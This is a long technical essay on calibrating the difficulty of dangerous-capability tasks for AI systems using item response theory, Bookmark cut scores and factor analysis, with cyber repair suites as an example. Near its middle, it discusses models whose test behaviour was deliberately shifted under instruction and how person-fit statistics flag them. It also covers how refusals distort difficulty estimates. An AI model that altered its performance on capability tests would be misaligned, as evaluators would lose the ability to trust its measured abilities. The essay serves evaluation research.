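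There is also evidence that families matter. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) analysed more than 6,500 model entries on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. On the questions about government and politics, models derived from Mistral's models mostly formed a separate band. Their estimated abilities differed from those of other models with similar average performance, which means that they did well on different questions. Assuming a correlation near zero is therefore as hard to defend as assuming one of 0.3, and evaluators would have to estimate it for their own tasks.

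Large collections contain fewer distinct models than their size suggests. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) used 1,000 entries from a public leaderboard of open models and found that these came from 869 distinct sets of weights and only 50 combinations of family and size. They consider this redundancy harmless for estimating difficulties from so many models. If the 50 groups were equal in size and had a within-group correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 entries would carry about as much information as 150 independent ones, which is still far more than any suite of dangerous tasks has.

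### What repeated attempts can fix

Running the same system on a task many times reduces the luck within that system. It does nothing about the other source of error, which is that the systems in the sample may happen to have unusual strengths or weaknesses on that task. A rough formula separates the two:

variance of the difficulty = (v + 1 / (k × p(1 − p))) / n

Here n is the number of independent systems, k is the number of attempts each system makes, and v is the variance, in squared logits, of the systems' departures from the common difficulty. The table assumes 30 systems, a 50% success rate and departures with a standard deviation of one logit.

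| Attempts per system | Standard error from luck | Standard error from the choice of systems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

The first ten attempts are worth paying for, but the next ninety add very little. If the 30 systems came from six families whose members all shared the same departures, the choice of systems would contribute 0.41 instead of 0.18, and more attempts could not bring the total below 0.41.

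The numerical-estimate experiment gives a rough idea of how similar a model's repeated answers are. Across its four sets of results, the errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.73 to 0.91, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for two answers from different models. Attempts at a long hacking task may vary more, because an early choice can change the steps that follow.

Repeated attempts are a good way to find out whether the order of difficulty differs between systems, even though they are a poor way to estimate the average order for untested systems. If a system gets one attempt at each task, solves a hard one and fails an easy one, an evaluator cannot tell whether it has an unusual strength or was lucky. Twenty attempts at each task would usually be enough to tell.

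### Rules from small human samples

Test developers who work with small groups, such as candidates for a specialist medical certificate, have rules for how many people they need to calibrate an item. Linacre (1994), in *Sample Size and Item Calibration Stability*, derives his from the same standard error. With N test takers, the standard error is 2/√N for an item they have about a 50% chance of getting right, and about 3/√N for one where the chance is 87% or 13%. A 99% confidence interval extends 2.6 standard errors on each side, so estimating an item's difficulty to within one logit requires a standard error of 0.385, which means 27 to 61 test takers, depending on how hard the item is for them.

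| Difficulty correct to within | Confidence | Minimum sample, from well-matched to poorly matched items | Recommended sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 logit | 95% | 16–36 | 30 |
| 1 logit | 99% | 27–61 | 50 |
| Half a logit | 95% | 64–144 | 100 |
| Half a logit | 99% | 108–243 | 150 |

Linacre recommends 250 test takers for high-stakes uses and 500 for adverse circumstances. He also advises adding 10% to 40% to a sample if testing conditions differ, as they do when developers run their models in different scaffolds. *Sample Size Again* (Wright and Tennant, 1996) recommends 200 people for estimates within half a logit at 99% confidence, which is slightly more cautious than Linacre's advice.

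Thirty systems would therefore meet a respectable standard, but that standard allows an error of one logit either way. In the five-item booklet used earlier to illustrate the Bookmark method, neighbouring tasks were 0.8 or 0.9 logits apart. In a 40-task booklet covering the same range, they would be about 0.09 logits apart.

Another of Linacre's rules of thumb is that an item needs at least eight correct and eight incorrect responses before one can be reasonably confident that its difficulty is within a logit of its stable value. With 30 systems, only tasks that between 8 and 22 of them solve meet this rule. A task with a 10% success rate would need about 80 systems to produce eight successes. The rule is particularly awkward for capability triggers because the tasks nearest a trigger for future systems are the least likely to meet it.

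These rules are lenient because they were mostly meant for measuring people. Linacre cites Wright and Douglas, who found that random errors of up to half a logit in the item difficulties had no practical effect on test takers' scores, even on fairly short tests. *Item Recalibration and Stability* (Lunz and Bergstrom, 1995) reports the same contrast between item difficulties and scores in real data from a computer-adaptive test, which chooses each candidate's questions based on earlier answers. Lunz and Bergstrom started with 549 candidates and 92 items, each with between 113 and 395 responses, and then recalibrated the items on random samples of 30, 50 and 100 candidates.

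| Candidates in the sample | Items with any responses | Responses per item |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 88 | 8–24 |
| 50 | 92 | 9–40 |
| 100 | 92 | 16–73 |

The item difficulties were "quite unstable", but when Lunz and Bergstrom used them to estimate the candidates' abilities, no estimate moved by more than its standard error of 0.3 logits.

Measurement Research Associates' *Comparison of Item Performance with Large and Small Samples* (2010) reports a similar pattern in two certification examinations, one with fewer than 20 candidates and the other with more than 1,000. The average standard error of an item's difficulty was 0.68 logits with the small group and 0.06 with the large one. The reliability of the candidates' scores hardly differed, at 0.86 and 0.89. Because the two groups took different tests, this comparison is looser than Lunz and Bergstrom's.

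Ability estimates stay reliable because each one depends on many tasks, and errors in the tasks' estimated difficulties mostly cancel. With 30 systems and a 10% success rate, a task's estimated difficulty has a standard error of 0.61 logits. If 40 tasks each have this standard error and their errors are independent, together they shift a system's estimated ability by about 0.1 logits.

A Bookmark cut score is the location of a single item, so there is no such averaging and the item's full error of 0.61 logits passes into the cut score. An evaluator could then measure a system well but compare it with a badly placed threshold. Small-sample studies that find accurate ability estimates support leaderboard rankings, but they do not show that a Bookmark panel can rely on the order of the tasks.

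### Simulations of AI benchmarks

Sets of AI models differ from human samples in more than size. Benchmarks often have thousands of questions and only a few dozen models, whereas a school test usually has far more test-takers than questions. The models may also fall into clusters of strong and weak ones. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested how well the usual methods work under these conditions. They took item properties and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and used them to simulate response matrices under three common IRT models. Because they had set the true values, they could check how accurately each method recovered them.

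Jiang and colleagues compared four estimation methods on whether the computation was feasible and how reliable the model rankings, predicted scores and item properties were. Marginal maximum likelihood finds the item properties that make the results most likely, averaged over an assumed distribution of abilities. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many sets of plausible values and gives their distribution. Variational inference replaces that distribution with a simpler one that is faster to fit. The pseudo-Siamese estimator is a neural network with one branch for the model and another for the item.

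No method was suitable in all 18,000 simulated conditions. The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks, and the methods that did scale could give unreliable rankings and estimates of item properties when there were few models or when abilities were not normally distributed.

A suite of dangerous tasks such as CyBench, which has 40 tasks, is small enough for the slower estimation methods, so an evaluator does not need the ones designed for large datasets. But a better method cannot make up for having results from only a few systems. In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu with 25 to 1,000 test takers and 100 items, the error in the estimated item properties fell roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of test takers. At that rate, an evaluator with 30 systems would need 90 more to halve the error.

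The distribution of the systems' abilities affects precision even if the estimator is perfect. Suppose 15 systems have an ability of −2 logits and 15 have an ability of 2. A task with a difficulty of zero has an average success rate of 50%, as in the first example, but the weak systems usually fail it and the strong ones usually solve it. The standard error is 0.56 instead of 0.37, and two tasks 0.3 logits apart come out in the wrong order 35% of the time. Enlarging a sample with old, weak models would therefore do little to help order the tasks that only frontier models can solve.

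Researchers nevertheless use very small sets of systems. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, introduced the pseudo-Siamese estimator and fitted it to 12 models on 11 benchmarks. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) notes that this estimator and the methods usually compared with it report one best value for each item, with no measure of uncertainty, and proposes a way to add one to a trained network. If the booklet included uncertainty ranges, a panel could at least see which pages the results fail to separate.

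### High correlations and swapped neighbours

Studies of IRT on AI benchmarks often summarise the accuracy of the difficulties by a single correlation, which can look excellent while the order is poor. Imagine 50 tasks evenly spaced over 6 logits, each with a standard error of 0.37. The true difficulties have a standard deviation of 1.77, so the correlation between true and estimated difficulty is

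1.77 / √(1.77² + 0.37²) = 0.98

However, neighbouring tasks are only 0.12 logits apart, and 41% of neighbouring pairs are in the wrong order. A typical task is about three pages from its true place. The correlation is high because the errors are small compared with the whole range of difficulty, but they are three times the gap between neighbours. With 100 tasks over the same range, the correlation would be almost the same, but 45% of neighbouring pairs would be in the wrong order.

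Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, make the most optimistic case for small samples. They calibrated 21 benchmarks on 12 language models, chosen to cover a wide range of ability, with 4 to 32 attempts per question. Then they removed one model at a time and recalibrated. On every benchmark, the new difficulties had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the originals, and the lowest single correlation was 0.91. They concluded that 12 models were enough to produce stable difficulties.

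But each recalibration used 11 of the same 12 models, so the two sets of estimates shared most of their errors. Even if all the questions were equally difficult and the estimates differed only by chance, an average over 12 models would have a correlation of √(11/12), or 0.96, with an average over 11 of them. If the models contribute about equally, the expected leave-one-out correlation is 0.99 even when estimates from two separate sets of 12 models correlate at only about 0.78. The check shows that no single model dominates the results, but it gives little evidence of how another 12 models would order the questions.

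Paquin and Jain used a stronger check. They calibrated MMLU separately on two random, non-overlapping groups of 500 models, and the two sets of difficulties had a correlation of 0.992. The Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliability changes with sample size, gives a rough estimate of about 0.88 for two groups of 30 models and about 0.75 for two groups of 12. These estimates may be too high, because both groups of 500 contained the same model families.

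Sun and colleagues also report how often individual models contradicted the order. They ranked the questions by average success rate and counted the pairs in which a model solved the easier question less often than the harder one. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the average leave-one-out rank correlation was 0.99, and 25% of pairs were contradictory. On a set of logical puzzles about the order of five objects, 29% were. Some of these contradictions are due to chance, since each model had only four attempts at each question.

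In four sets of agent tasks, with data from 15 to 66 systems, between 6% and 18% of pairs were contradictory. Each system attempted each task only once, and when a system solves both tasks in a pair or fails both, its result cannot count as a contradiction. The lower figures are therefore not evidence of a firmer order.

A measure of each item's stability would be more useful to a Bookmark panel. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), which calibrates translated questions separately in each language, uses the standard deviation of each item's rank, because overall agreement can be high even when single items change rank a lot. An evaluator could compute the same figure by repeatedly drawing model families at random, with replacement, and recalibrating the tasks each time. Drawing whole families would preserve the correlation among their members.

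### Getting more out of the same systems

If new systems are not available, an evaluator can try to reduce the error by estimating fewer quantities. The Rasch model does this by giving every task the same discrimination. Sun and colleagues compared it with the two-parameter model using a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters, and the Rasch model scored better on 21 of 25 benchmarks. On the other four, the estimation procedure for the two-parameter model had problems. The estimates for models with two or three abilities mostly did not reach stable values.

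These results are a good reason to use the Rasch model with 12 systems. They are weaker evidence that the tasks have equal discriminations, because the criterion favours the simpler model whenever there are too few data to justify the more complex one. If discriminations differ, treating them as equal replaces a random error with a systematic one. The order becomes stable from sample to sample, but it may be wrong for systems stronger or weaker than those in the sample.

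Adding more systems does not always make the two-parameter model usable either. In Takayama and Shimizu's analysis of MMLU, which included thousands of language models, 121 of the 270 high school mathematics questions had an estimated discrimination of zero. The two-parameter model cannot define a difficulty for such a question, because the chance of answering it correctly is the same at every ability. If the discrimination is just above zero, small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated difficulty. An evaluator would have to leave these questions out of the booklet or place them some other way.

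Evaluators can also steady the estimates with a prior, a distribution that expresses what they believe about a difficulty before seeing the results. Sun and colleagues gave every question the same normal prior, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average and prevents infinite ones. However, under the Rasch model, when every system has tried every task, a common prior does not change the order of the tasks, and those with equal success counts remain tied.

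A prior can change the order of the tasks only if it contains information about each task. A predicted difficulty with a standard error of two logits carries as much information as the result from one system with a 50% chance of success. With a standard error of one logit, it carries as much as results from four such systems, or from eleven systems with a 10% chance. Accurate predictions would therefore be most useful for hard tasks, where results are least informative.

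Attempts to predict difficulty from a question's text have had discouraging results. The best method Paquin and Jain tried, which used the full text of each MMLU question and its subject, explained 16% of the variation in difficulty. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) found that language models' predictions for medical examination questions correlated too weakly with real difficulty to replace trials with examinees, but could supplement a calibration when responses are scarce.

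The remaining approach is to record more than success or failure. On multiple-choice questions, some models output the probability they assign to each option. Ordinary marking would give a score of 1 both to a model that assigns the correct answer 55% and to one that assigns it 95%, but the probabilities preserve the difference. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) calibrates questions from such probabilities. Takayama and Shimizu developed a method called fractional-response calibration, which combines them with ordinary right-or-wrong results on one scale.

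The method treats the probability as a fractional success. It assumes that the average probability follows the same curve as the average rate of correct answers, and fits the two-parameter model to both kinds of result together. A fraction between 0 and 1 never varies more than a right-or-wrong score with the same average, and usually varies less, so each AI system provides more information.

In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 with right-or-wrong results reduced the error in the item properties slightly more than adding another 100 right-or-wrong models. But adding right-or-wrong results to 100 models with probabilities at first increased the error, because the method gave the noisier results equal weight. The gain also depends on how much the probabilities vary between repeated queries. They chose the amount of variation for the simulation and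 did not measure it on real models.

The assumption of a common curve was doubtful in the real data. For 22 models on MMLU, probabilities came from one leaderboard and right-or-wrong results came from another, and the right-or-wrong results tended to give higher ability estimates. Much of the gap came from the scoring, since a model that gives the correct option a probability of 55% gets full marks when only its top choice counts. Mixing the two kinds of result could therefore distort the difficulties if some tasks had mostly one kind and the rest had mostly the other.

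A bigger problem for dangerous-capability tests is that answer probabilities may not be available. Some developers do not release them, and a model that reasons before it answers has no single probability at the start. A hacking task also has no list of options to assign probabilities to. The nearest equivalent is the share of repeated attempts that succeed. This reduces the effect of luck on each system's result, but the evaluator still has the same 30 systems from the same six families.

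## Whether AI test results show one ability or several

Thirty systems from six families are too few to show how many abilities a suite of dangerous tasks draws on. By contrast, hundreds or thousands of models have been tested on general benchmarks. If the models that do well at mathematics also do well at law, coding and logic puzzles, a single order of difficulty for dangerous tasks becomes more plausible. Researchers have looked for this pattern with factor analysis, a method psychologists developed to study human intelligence.

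### How factor analysis counts abilities

Factor analysis usually starts from a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. It takes the correlations between the columns and looks for a few hidden variables, called factors, that would produce them:

score = loading 1 × factor 1 + loading 2 × factor 2 + … + error

Each benchmark has loadings, which measure how strongly it depends on each factor. The error covers whatever is specific to that benchmark, such as an unusual answer format. A dominant first factor is a single hidden variable that has high loadings on nearly every benchmark and accounts for most of the variation in scores. It could be a general ability or anything else that raises all the scores together, such as model size.

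To choose the number of factors, analysts look at eigenvalues, which measure how much variation each factor captures, where one unit is the variation of a single benchmark. If 12 benchmarks all correlate at 0.8, the first eigenvalue is 1 + 11 × 0.8 = 9.8 out of a total of 12, or 82%. Parallel analysis generates random tables of the same size as the data and keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues are larger than the random ones. The older Kaiser rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above one. Other analysts add factors until the model reproduces the correlations closely enough. These methods often give different numbers of factors for the same data.

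### Evidence for one ability

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes an early large study by Ilić and Gignac (2024). They started with 3,862 language models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and removed near-duplicates until 591 were left. A statistical model with a general factor and a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge fitted the test results. The general factor had an average loading of 0.81 and accounted for about 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac had expected the tests to divide into abilities like those in a standard theory of human cognition, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but no statistical model of that kind fitted acceptably.

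Newer models show a similar pattern. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76.

Nearly all language models first learn to predict the next word of internet text. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) hypothesize in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* that this shared objective dominates performance on all kinds of benchmark, despite the later training that developers add. If so, a single ability might describe AI models better than it describes people. The hypothesis seems less secure for models that receive a lot of later training on particular kinds of work, such as programming.

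Their method for finding faulty questions gives the idea some indirect support. It assumes that success on one sound question should make success on another more likely, and it ranks questions by how badly they violate this assumption. On a set of high school mathematics questions, the method ranked a randomly chosen faulty question as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one 91% of the time. That accuracy would be unlikely unless the assumption mostly held for sound questions. The paper also warns that the method may flag too many questions when a test measures several abilities. In a hazard suite, it might flag the one sound task that needs an unusual skill.

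### Evidence for several

Other analyses of similar data keep more factors. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reviews several, including studies by Burnell and colleagues (2023) and Maimon and colleagues (2026).

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 2, one of them general |
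| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 |

The number of factors found tends to rise with the number of tests, and it also depends on the rule for deciding how many to keep. Maimon and colleagues used the Kaiser rule and a threshold for total variance explained, which generally keep more factors than parallel analysis.

Kearns analysed 19 kinds of reasoning puzzle from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. Parallel analysis kept five factors, but one explained 72% of the variation the puzzles shared. Model size accounted for 47% of the variation in that factor, and Kearns regards the factor as largely a stand-in for size. Much of the agreement between puzzles remained after Kearns subtracted the scores predicted from each model's size, with the average correlation falling from 0.64 to 0.48.

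Kearns then fitted a model in which size influences the abilities. The dominant factor split into three, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. However, this model also replaced percentage scores with log-odds, which stretch out differences near the top and bottom of the scale. A model that used log-odds but didn't allow for size gave almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%), which suggests that the change of scale split the factor. In Zhu's data the same change had the opposite effect, raising the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%. Rotating the factors can also move variation from one to another without changing how well the model fits. The largest factor's share is therefore a poor guide to how many abilities there are.

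A better approach is to test whether extra abilities help predict results left out of the analysis. Zhu tried this on 96 configurations of recent models (a configuration is a model at one reasoning setting), all with scores on 12 benchmarks in July 2026. Parallel analysis supported only one factor, since the second eigenvalue was 0.91, well below the 1.57 that random data could reach. Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other eleven. For the four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work, three factors accounted for 81% of the variation, compared with 77% for a simple average of the other scores. Three factors also did better on most of the remaining benchmarks. The advantage held for linear prediction methods, which fitted best, but reversed for decision-tree methods.

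These results are compatible, because with only 96 rows a second ability can be too weak to stand out from random data and still improve predictions a little. Someone building a leaderboard could reasonably ignore an improvement of four percentage points, but a Bookmark panel might not be able to, because the variation that one factor misses puts tasks in a different order for different models.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyzes individual questions instead of benchmark totals. It compares six possible structures using results from more than 4,000 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, and tests each structure on held-out answers.

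| Structure | Right answer rated likelier than wrong one | Error in reproducing correlations |
|---|---|---|
| One general ability | 90% | 0.06 |
| Six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | 95% | 0.09 |
| One general ability plus one per benchmark | 95% | 0.05 |
| Six correlated abilities | 73% | 0.05 |

The first column of figures gives the chance that the model assigned a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen incorrect one. The structure combining a general ability with benchmark-specific abilities did best overall. The fourth structure reproduced the correlations well but predicted new answers poorly, which is a sign of overfitting. Under every structure, some questions were more closely related than the abilities could explain, so local independence failed. A hazard suite assembled from several existing benchmarks might have the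 same problem, with each source adding its own ability.

The extra abilities may still be too similar to change the order of difficulty much. Paquin and Jain, whose calibration of MMLU gave very stable difficulties, also fitted a model with one ability for its science and mathematics questions and another for the rest. This model predicted held-back answers better than a model with one ability, but the correlation between the two abilities was 0.965. In the earlier example of a programming task A and a laboratory task B, B is easier only for systems whose laboratory knowledge exceeds their programming ability by more than the gap in overall difficulty divided by 1.2. If each ability has a standard deviation of one logit, a correlation of 0.965 gives the difference between them a standard deviation of 0.26 logits. B would then be easier for 26% of systems if the gap were 0.2 logits, and for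 fewer than one in a thousand if it were 1 logit.

The two abilities were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other for 83.5% of the models, but Qwen2-72B was 0.88 standard deviations stronger in science and mathematics. On the same assumption, an imbalance of that size could reverse the order of difficulty of two tasks like A and B when they are up to about one logit apart. Paquin and Jain found that models tuned for reasoning also tended to be stronger in science and mathematics, and that some questions were easier for one model family than for another after allowing for overall ability.

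*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, comes closest to measuring dangerous capability. Ai2 fitted a statistical model that allows for several abilities to the answers of 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. It found two main dimensions, general reasoning and safety, and found them again each time it repeated the analysis. One of the benchmarks was WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge. Models with stronger general reasoning tended to have more of this knowledge, with a correlation of 0.89. (Ai2 reports it as −0.89 because its WMDP score rewards a model for lacking the knowledge or refusing to give it.) The correlation between hazardous knowledge and the safety dimension was small and not statistically significant.

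This is encouraging for a single order, because it suggests that dangerous knowledge mostly comes with general ability. But knowing facts about pathogens is only part of what a hazard suite tests, and all the models dated from March 2025 or earlier. Ai2 also notes that a different mix of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. An ability that none of the benchmarks test cannot appear as a factor. Haznitrama and colleagues found that ten multimodal models' scores on a visual pattern test had a correlation of only 0.09 with their average on standard benchmarks. Ten models is a very small sample, but if the result is right, a general factor can leave out an ability as basic as reasoning about pictures.

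### Safety benchmarks and refusals

Factor analysis finds several abilities when the tests are different enough. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected the answers of 192 language models to 5,255 questions from eight safety benchmarks. They ran the factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three 77%.

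They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost uncorrelated (0.01). Some benchmarks rewarded opposite behaviour. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward refusing harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that did well on the first two tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77.

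The evidence for more than one factor is stronger than the evidence for exactly three. One version of parallel analysis kept three factors and another kept two. In an analysis of single questions, a criterion that penalises extra parameters favoured two factors, while predictions for held-back models kept improving up to four, though the gain from three to four was much smaller. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could not settle the exact number even with 134 models and thousands of questions, and they treat only "at least two" as a firm conclusion.

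These benchmarks measure whether a model refuses and whether it tells the truth, not whether it could build a weapon or break into a network. The three factors are therefore not evidence that dangerous capabilities divide into three.

If a model refuses a dangerous task, an automatic scorer may record a failure. Tasks that sound alarming would then look hard, and the order of difficulty would depend on how cautious the tested models were. If a developer calibrated the booklet on models that often refuse, the order could be wrong for a version without refusal training, which might complete the alarming tasks easily. Evaluators can avoid this by testing models that do not refuse, or by treating refusals as missing results.

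The safety data also add to the evidence that difficulty curves cross. Within each benchmark, the most discriminating questions discriminated roughly ten times as strongly as the least discriminating. A significance test rejected the Rasch model's assumption that all questions discriminate equally on all eight benchmarks. Yet the Rasch model scored better on seven of them under a criterion that strongly penalises extra parameters, so Sun and colleagues' similar result is compatible with large differences in discrimination.

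### How far general benchmarks can vouch for hazard suites

Most of these samples include both very weak and very strong models. Those in the MMLU sample, for example, range from 3.2 million parameters to more than 180 billion. When models differ this much, the strong ones beat the weak ones at almost everything, which raises all the correlations between tests. A capability trigger concerns only the strongest systems, and test scores may correlate much less among them, an effect statisticians call restriction of range.

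To illustrate the effect, suppose each ability is the sum of a general part, shared by all abilities, and a specific part with a standard deviation of one logit. The table shows the correlation between two abilities and the first factor's share for ten tests that each measure one ability without error. It also shows the share of systems for which task B is easier than task A when B's overall difficulty is one logit greater. This reversal occurs when a system's laboratory knowledge exceeds its programming ability by more than 1 / 1.2 = 0.83 logits.

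| Spread of general ability (standard deviation) | Correlation | First factor's share | Systems that find B easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 logits | 0.8 | 82% | 28% |
| 1 logit | 0.5 | 55% | 28% |
| Half a logit | 0.2 | 28% | 28% |

The last column does not change because the general part cancels out when one ability is subtracted from the other, so the difference always has a standard deviation of 1.41 logits. Adding weak models to the sample raises the correlation and makes the first factor look dominant, but it does not make the order of the tasks more stable. A correlation shows how stable the order is only if the spread of abilities in logits is also known. If the two MMLU abilities had a standard deviation of two logits instead of one, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of 0.53 logits. About 6% of systems, instead of less than 0.1%, would then have the lead of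 0.83 logits needed to reverse A and B when the tasks are one logit apart.

Zhu provides the closest available evidence on strong models. In that sample, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation, so it does not vanish among recent models. But the models had different release dates, which accounted for about half of the variation in the factor. Adjusting for release date reduced the factor's share to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this change ran from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall, so the data can't show how much of the factor would remain among models released at the same time.

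Correlations among existing models cannot establish that new models will keep improving at everything together. If they do, a defender of the booklet could argue that it does not matter whether the factor is really size or progress.

Agreement between benchmark totals is also much weaker evidence than agreement about single tasks. Imagine two benchmarks of 100 tasks each. Every system has a general ability and a separate strength or weakness on each task, both with a standard deviation of one logit. The separate strengths mostly cancel out in an average over 100 tasks, so systems' average positions on the two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.99. Yet for two tasks one logit apart in difficulty, 24% of systems would find the nominally harder one easier, because their separate strength on it is more than a logit greater than on the other task. Most of the factor analyses above used totals,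 so they would have produced one dominant factor from these data.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 pairs of models whose abilities were so similar that a 40-question test could not tell them apart on any of the eight safety benchmarks. The two models in a pair still got different results on a median of 1,052 questions, about a fifth of the set. Some of these differences are noise. When the researchers questioned the same model twice, its results changed on about 3% of the questions in one benchmark and about 25% in another, where the automatic judge was less stable.

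General benchmarks therefore give us reason to expect that strong systems will usually do better than weak ones on a hazard suite, much as the essential unidimensionality of school tests justifies a single score. They provide only modest evidence for a coarse order of task difficulty, and almost none for the order of tasks on neighbouring pages of the booklet.

### What would settle the question for one suite

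More leaderboard entries would not help much, because many are copies of a few base models. These copies make results look too precise and bias the structure towards the largest model families, as Hardy, Reuel and colleagues point out. For a hazard suite, a useful sample would be systems close to the trigger in ability, from as many independent developers as possible, all tested with the same scaffold and budget.

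Factor analysis of 30 systems and 40 tasks would miss abilities that only a few tasks share, because random results alone produce several large eigenvalues in a sample this small. By a standard approximation, parallel analysis would keep a second factor only if its eigenvalue were roughly four or more, a tenth of all the variation. Two tasks that shared an unusual ability could not reach that threshold, because together they contribute only two units of variation. A suite could therefore pass this test for a single ability and still contain two tasks next to the bookmark that are out of order for some systems.

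Checking the order itself would be more direct. Before seeing the results, the evaluator chooses pairs of tasks likely to lie on opposite sides of the bookmark. Every system then attempts both tasks in each pair many times. Fifty attempts at each task are enough to detect most reversals of one logit when success rates are near 50%, because the two rates would be about 62% and 38%, a difference of 2.5 standard errors. Harder tasks need more attempts.

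The strength of this evidence depends on the number of independent systems tested. Even if none of them reverses the order of a given pair of tasks, the true share of systems that would reverse it could still be as high as the figures below, at 95% confidence.

| Independent systems with no reversal | Largest plausible share with a reversal |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

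The figures apply to systems like those in the sample. To test whether the order holds for new systems, the evaluator should set it using older systems and check it on ones released later, especially those trained in a new way. If a statistical model with several abilities predicts the later results clearly better than a model with one, including on tasks near the bookmark, a single booklet is unsuitable.

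Evaluators can keep running a version of this check after the trigger is in place. Psychometricians use person-fit statistics to find test takers who fail easy items and solve hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied one to models that they had told to act with maximum caution during a safety test, with the threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary models. When the instruction affected only some of the questions, the statistic flagged at least 80% of the runs. When it affected every question, the statistic flagged only 35%, because the results shifted across the whole test and looked like those of a model with a different ability. An evaluator could run the same statistic on each new system that takes a hazard suite. A flagged system's score may not mean what the panel intended when it placed the bookmark, so the evaluator would need to look at which dangerous tasks the system solved.

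## What the results of real cyber and biology tasks show

Checking an order of difficulty directly requires results for individual tasks, and few are public for dangerous capabilities. Software security has the best coverage. In the autumn of 2026, two teams published item response models of security tasks. Both task suites test defence, in which an AI agent (a model that works through tools over many steps) has to find and repair vulnerabilities in a program. The results are also relevant to offensive suites because an attacker has to find vulnerabilities too. But an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to fix them all and keep the program working.

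### Eleven agents on 250 repairs

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find and repair vulnerabilities that the team inserted into real open-source programs. An agent has one hour and receives the code and a description of the threats the program faces, with no hint of what is wrong or where. A repair counts only if it blocks the team's exploits and leaves the program's normal functions intact. Eleven models from different families, each in a coding scaffold, made four attempts at each of the 250 tasks. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded on 67% of its attempts.

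The team fitted a Rasch model to the results, then refitted it to 300 bootstrap samples (random redraws of the data) to see how much the estimates varied. The model placed 66 tasks above the strongest agent's ability, meaning the agent had less than a 50% chance of succeeding at each. Across the refits, the 95% interval for the number of such tasks was 48 to 78.

In a 250-page booklet, the best agent's chance would therefore drop below one half after page 184, but the drop could plausibly come anywhere from page 172 to page 202. A trigger set in advance would lie beyond this point, so a panel would begin with a landmark uncertain by 30 pages. The interval doesn't show how far any single task could move. Some of its width may come from uncertainty about the agent's ability, which shifts the landmark without moving the tasks. Two of the hardest tasks could also swap places without changing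 the landmark.

The order within the hardest tasks is weaker still, because many of them are tied. Every agent attempted every task four times, so the Rasch order is the order of success counts out of 44. On a task of median difficulty, the model gives the strong, middle and weak groups of agents success rates of 77%, 61% and 42%. From these figures, a task at the strongest agent's level should have 13 or 14 successes. The 66 tasks beyond that level have lower counts, and 20 of them have no successes. The other 46 share 13 or 14 possible counts, an average of more than three tasks per count. Whoever assembled the booklet would need another way to order the tied tasks.

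A difference of one or two successes also means little. The standard error of a task's estimated difficulty is about 0.34 logits for a task at the strongest agents' level, and 0.61 for a task two logits harder, where about three successes are expected. These standard errors include only chance variation in the 44 attempts, not the effect of which models were chosen.

The agents seem to have different strengths. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks at least once that GPT-6 Astra never solved, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never solved. Pairing each of the 33 with each of the 17 gives 561 pairs whose order of difficulty differs between the two agents' results. Luck must account for many of these, because if both agents had a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt, exactly one of them would solve it within four attempts 48% of the time.

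Success rates by type of weakness suggest the same conclusion. GPT-6 Astra came fourth overall but had the highest success rates on cryptography and secrets (79.5%) and on supply chains and data integrity (77.8%). Each type had only 17 to 40 tasks, so these leads could also be due to chance.
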